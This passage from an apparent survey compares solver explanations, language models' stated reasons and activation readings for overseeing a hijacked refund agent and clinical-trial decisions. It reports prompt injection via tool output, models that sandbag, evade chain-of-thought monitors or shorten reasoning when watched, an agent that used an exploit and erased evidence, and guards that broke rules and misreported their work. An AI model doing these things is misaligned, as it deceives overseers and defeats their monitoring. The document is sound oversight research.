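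## How do they compare with a language model's own reasons and with readings of its internals?

Suppose an attacker plants a gift card number in a tool's output, and the agent proposes sending the $450 refund to that card. The core {a, R2, f3} explains why the gate blocks the call but not why the agent proposed it. An overseer needs to know both, because a hijacked agent may soon find a harmful call that the rules allow.

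When a language model makes the decision itself, its stated reasons are an alternative to a solver's explanation of the verdict. To explain the agent's proposal, the overseer has to rely on what the agent writes or on readings of its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can test all of these explanations in much the same way, by changing whatever is given as the reason and checking whether the decision changes too.

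### A solver and language models on the same decisions

The closest direct comparison comes from medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria into constraints and looks for each condition in the patient's record. If the record doesn't settle a condition, a written policy may supply a default value. Otherwise the condition stays open. Z3 then does three things:

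1. It checks whether the criteria and the patient's known values can all hold. If they can, the patient counts as eligible.
2. It gives values to the open conditions, and VERDICT reports these as assumptions.
3. It finds the fewest values that would have to change to reverse the decision, using MaxSMT, which extends MaxSAT to numbers and other data types. VERDICT calls these the pivotal conditions.

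For a rejected patient, the pivotal conditions are a smallest MCS when the criteria are treated as hard constraints and the patient's values as soft ones. For an accepted patient, they are a smallest contrastive explanation. In the blocked refund example, if the rules and the payment were hard constraints, the pivotal conditions would be either {f2, f3} or {f1, f3}, and the solver would return only one of these sets.

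"Eligible" is a weak verdict here, like "satisfiable" in Winston and colleagues' gate. In one example, VERDICT accepted a 65-year-old man for a trial on blood clots in the lungs, although the record confirmed only that he was old enough. But it also listed twelve items to confirm at the first visit, so a clinician could see how much was missing. A refund gate could similarly report "assumes that a manager has approved". The list of assumptions needs care, because it also includes conditions that can't affect the decision but that Z3 gives values to anyway.

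### Changing the stated reason

The researchers call a decision-maker self-faithful if changing the conditions it cites as pivotal reverses its decision. They tested this on rejected patients. One language model rewrote each patient's record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, and another discarded rewrites that were incoherent or created new obstacles. The original system then judged the remaining records.

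VERDICT is guaranteed to pass within its formal representation because the changed values satisfy the criteria. The full test is harder because a language model has to reread the rewritten record. In the baseline systems, a language model makes the decision. All used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except where the table lists GPT-5.

| System | Decisions that flipped | Adjusted for a clinician's audit (95% interval) |
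|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56 to 95) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning | 65.0% | 72.7% (65 to 82) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56 to 84) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41 to 61) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list what must change | 57.7% | 55.8% (44 to 67) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40 to 68) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17 to 30) |

VERDICT's unadjusted lead is large, but the audit makes it much less certain. A clinician approved only 7 of 15 rewritten records for VERDICT, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. After adjustment, VERDICT's interval overlaps with those of most baselines. The test also covered only changes from ineligible to eligible.

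A stated reason can be true and still fail the flip test. A MUS, for example, can fail when other conflicts remain, while an MCS passes. Some of the language models may likewise have given a real reason and left out others. However, LLMMatch flipped in only 57.7% of cases even when the prompt told it to list everything that had to change, so incomplete lists probably don't explain all the failures.

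### Accuracy and a clinician's preferences

The researchers compared decisions on 552 patient-trial pairs from the SIGIR 2016 benchmark and 363 from the TREC 2021 benchmark. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missing eligible patients and accepting ineligible ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Pairs | Model | VERDICT | Best baseline without a solver | Another system with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
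| 552 | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | Not tested |
| 552 | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | Not tested |
| 552 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | Not tested |
| 363 | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| 363 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 363 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT scored highest in every row, but its lead was small with GPT-4.1, the strongest model on the first benchmark. The last column also shows that adding a solver isn't enough to make decisions accurate. The correct answers for the 552 pairs came from five GPT-5 judges with differently worded prompts. A clinician who reviewed 32 of the labels, in a sample weighted toward contested cases, at first disagreed with 15. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician called ten of those 15 ambiguous. The 363 pairs are better evidence because they have official human judgments.

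Missing information caused more errors than translation did. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments 59 times. Of these disagreements, 31 came from how it filled gaps in the record and 10 from misread criteria. Even when the researchers gave language models verified facts and applied the policy for missing values to each condition, the models' decisions matched the policy in only 71% to 81% of cases. VERDICT applies such a policy consistently, but someone still has to choose a good one.

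A clinician also compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two baselines, ZSPM and LLMMatch, on 16 cases each, without knowing which system had written each explanation. VERDICT won 13 comparisons with ZSPM and tied three. It won 11 against LLMMatch, tied two and lost three. Its biggest advantage over ZSPM was in showing what could change the decision, where it scored 5.0 out of 5 and ZSPM scored 3.1.

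These results come from a coauthor's judgments of very few cases. In eight of them, only the baseline's decision matched the reference label, yet the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in five and the baseline's in two, with one tie. Some of those labels may be wrong, but it is worrying that a well-organized explanation could also make a wrong decision more attractive.

VERDICT's guarantee covers only the formal version of the criteria and the record. A language model writes the text that the clinician reads, and only the model's instructions keep that text consistent with the solver's output. The VERDICT paper warns that a solver's trace can look authoritative, so reviewers may check the extracted evidence less carefully than they would check ordinary prose. It recommends displaying the evidence at least as prominently as the solver's result.

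### What an agent writes before it acts

Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer or call a tool. If a hijacked refund agent writes "the order page says to use this gift card", an overseer learns where the instruction came from, which no core could show. The model can also give a rationale afterwards, but by then it may have no way to trace what led to the action.

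*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can fail to reflect the model's computation, and each needs its own test.

| What can go wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue |
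| The model needs the extra text in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance falls |

Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results for a full set of such tests. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

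A chain of thought can be useful without being completely faithful. It may omit the factor that decided a close case but still reveal that the agent is about to deceive a customer. A faithful chain of thought can also be useless, if the person or program monitoring it misses the warning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

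The newest evidence on monitorability is mostly discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

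Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a more specific warning from the system card. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Davies and Bearman report that Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible.

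Some evidence points the other way. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of later training. Emmons and colleagues, whom Davies and Bearman cite, found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning. OpenAI also believes that if its monitor had been running, it would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

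This is less reassuring for a refund agent than for one that plans a long cyberattack. Choosing where to send $450 takes little reasoning, so the agent may not need to write down what influenced it. OpenAI also suspects that evasion is mainly a risk in tasks that need less reasoning. A shop could make the problem worse by training its agent to write reasons that reviewers like. According to Davies and Bearman, penalizing certain content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

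### A permission carried over from an earlier case

A model can also be wrong about its own reasons without hiding anything. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that act as a gate, deciding whether to carry out another model's requests. In one set of tasks, the gate model had to withhold any refund above a limit unless a manager had approved it, which is almost exactly R1.

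Each guard worked through ten requests. The seventh was always forbidden. The third was either an ordinary request or a look-alike, which had the same kind of restriction as the seventh, except that someone with authority had lifted it. Allowing the look-alike was correct, but it made all 13 models more likely to allow the forbidden request later. Across all the tasks, the most affected model, Nemotron-3.5, broke the rule in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary request and in 813 of 1,536 after a look-alike. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 1 of 192 runs after an ordinary request and in 45 of 192 after a look-alike.

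Tian and colleagues then edited the guards' histories, replacing "allowed" with "skipped" for the look-alike, and the guards became more likely to skip the forbidden request too. Violations rose as the look-alike's value, such as the refund amount, approached that of the forbidden request. Both results suggest that the guards copied their earlier decision without checking whether the restriction still applied.

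The models' own words would have misled an overseer. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each call, most of the models they asked wrote "allowed" before breaking the rule. One guard deleted a file that was still under a legal hold, then summarized its work with "No legal hold conflicts encountered". But in the two Qwen models examined internally, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could distinguish the restricted item from an ordinary one as well with the look-alike present as without it. The information was still inside these models, although their decisions and stated verdicts didn't reflect it.

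A solver wouldn't make this mistake, because it evaluates R1 again for every refund. But the language model that supplies the solver's facts might carry an approval over from one refund to the next. In the experiment, writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect, which is another reason to take approvals from the shop's records. The main tests used small models with written reasoning switched off, so the effect may be weaker in the strongest current models.

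### Explaining an agent by imitating it

If an agent's own reasons are unreliable, a second model can try to explain its behavior from the outside. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree to imitate simulated rescue agents. A language model then turned the tree's path to each action into a short explanation.

The researchers asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as without any, and did not differ significantly from the odds with a human expert's explanations. The odds were also about 18 times as high as when a fixed template presented the same path. In Fouilhé and colleagues' planning study, by contrast, templates and a language model led to similar scores, so the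 quality of the template probably matters a great deal.

Participants couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations, and they showed no clear preference for these explanations over others that were much less useful for predicting the agent's behavior. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a good imitation of the agent doesn't establish what happened inside it. An overseer could use such an imitation to anticipate a refund agent's usual behavior, but it would be a poor way to discover that someone had recently hijacked the agent.

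### Turning activations into something readable

Activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything alone. A sparse autoencoder is a model that learns to rebuild each activation from a few recurring patterns, called features. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. One feature might respond to refunds and another to deception. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labeling as the least reliable stage, because a label that fits the original texts may not fit new ones.

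An attribution graph connects features across a model's layers and estimates how much each one contributed to later features and to the output. If a planted sentence hijacked a refund, a researcher might hope to trace a path from that sentence to the gift card in the tool call. Reading the graph takes training, and each graph covers only one output.

Newer methods turn an activation directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The first writes a description of an activation. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The better the reconstruction, the higher the first model's reward. They measure success as

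1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation and E the average over many cases. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Initial training on text summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Activation oracles are a related tool. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as versions of the monitored model that have learned to answer questions about its activations. An auditor could ask an oracle "does the model think the customer confirmed?", but has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder needs no question, so its output can include something the auditor hadn't thought of.

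### What the readings have revealed about motives

These descriptions have already helped auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Testing came up in the descriptions more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. When an early version of the model answered English messages in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

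Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cite two further audits in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. A command log would have revealed the cleanup, and a rule could have blocked it, but neither would have shown its purpose.

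### Do the readings name the real cause?

Training rewards a description for helping rebuild an activation, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false details, such as a king the text never mentioned, although the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur at several neighboring words are more reliable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* adds that training doesn't require a description to rule out competing accounts of the same activation.

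Researchers can check a description by changing it and seeing what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", a description of its activations suggested that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the description had captured some, but not all, of what influenced the output.

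Bazzani and Mossing instead built tests with known answers, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, a tool was broken and the model covered this up by inventing a result. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as false. A similar reading could be useful if a refund agent falsely claimed that a customer had confirmed. Scores on this test varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the method.

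In another test, a language model had to judge from the descriptions alone whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers checked its judgments by removing the hint and rerunning the model that had answered. Accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it, though the same changes improved most other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different situation.

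*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports this, having tested whether tools that read activations help predict whether editing a prompt will change a model's behavior. None of the three tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, even after a long automated search for better settings. When the edit changed the behavior, the tools' descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools do help auditors investigate models deliberately trained to misbehave, so they seem better at suggesting what to look for than at proving why a model behaved as it did.

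An engineer who already suspects the planted sentence doesn't need to read the model's activations, because removing the sentence and rerunning the agent is a more direct test. Reading the activations is most useful when nobody yet knows which sentence to remove.

Describing the activation at every word of a long transcript takes too much computation, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over longer passages. Averaging made the invented results easier to find until the averaged stretch became longer than the invented passage, but it hid information that appeared at only one point. A shop that uses another company's model usually can't see the model's activations and would have to rely on the developer's audits.

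### The methods side by side

The table assumes that the solver receives correctly translated rules and true facts.

| Method | Question | Guarantee | Depends on translation? | Cost | Readability | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal conflict (MUS) | Why did the gate block this? | The named constraints can't all hold | Yes | Low for a few dozen rules | Short, but leaves out the inferences | Mixed; helped in some planning tasks |
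| Minimal correction (MCS) | What would have to change? | The change removes every formal conflict | Yes | Low for a few dozen rules | Short, but someone must turn it into actions | One clinician liked VERDICT's; little testing apart from conflicts |
| Abductive explanation | Which facts guarantee this verdict? | The verdict holds whatever the other facts are | Yes for written rules, no for learned models | Low for rules, up to hours for neural networks | A checklist for rules, hundreds of pixels for images | No direct test |
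| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute? | None that the top inputs decide the verdict | No | Usually seconds to minutes | Easy to read and to misread | Many studies with mixed results |
| Stated reasons | Why did the model decide or act this way? | None | No | Very low | High, if the model writes ordinary language | One clinician mostly preferred VERDICT's |
| Imitation put into words | What does this agent tend to do, and why? | None about the agent itself | No | One training run, then a model call each time | High | Zhang and colleagues' 29 participants predicted better but missed false content |
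| Sparse features and attribution graphs | Which internal patterns led to this output? | None; researchers test them by intervening | No | High, and needs access to activations | Low without training | No test with overseers in the work above |
| Activations turned into text | What was the model representing as it acted? | None | No | High for long transcripts, and needs access to activations | High, but with false details | Mostly AI auditors and judges, not overseers |
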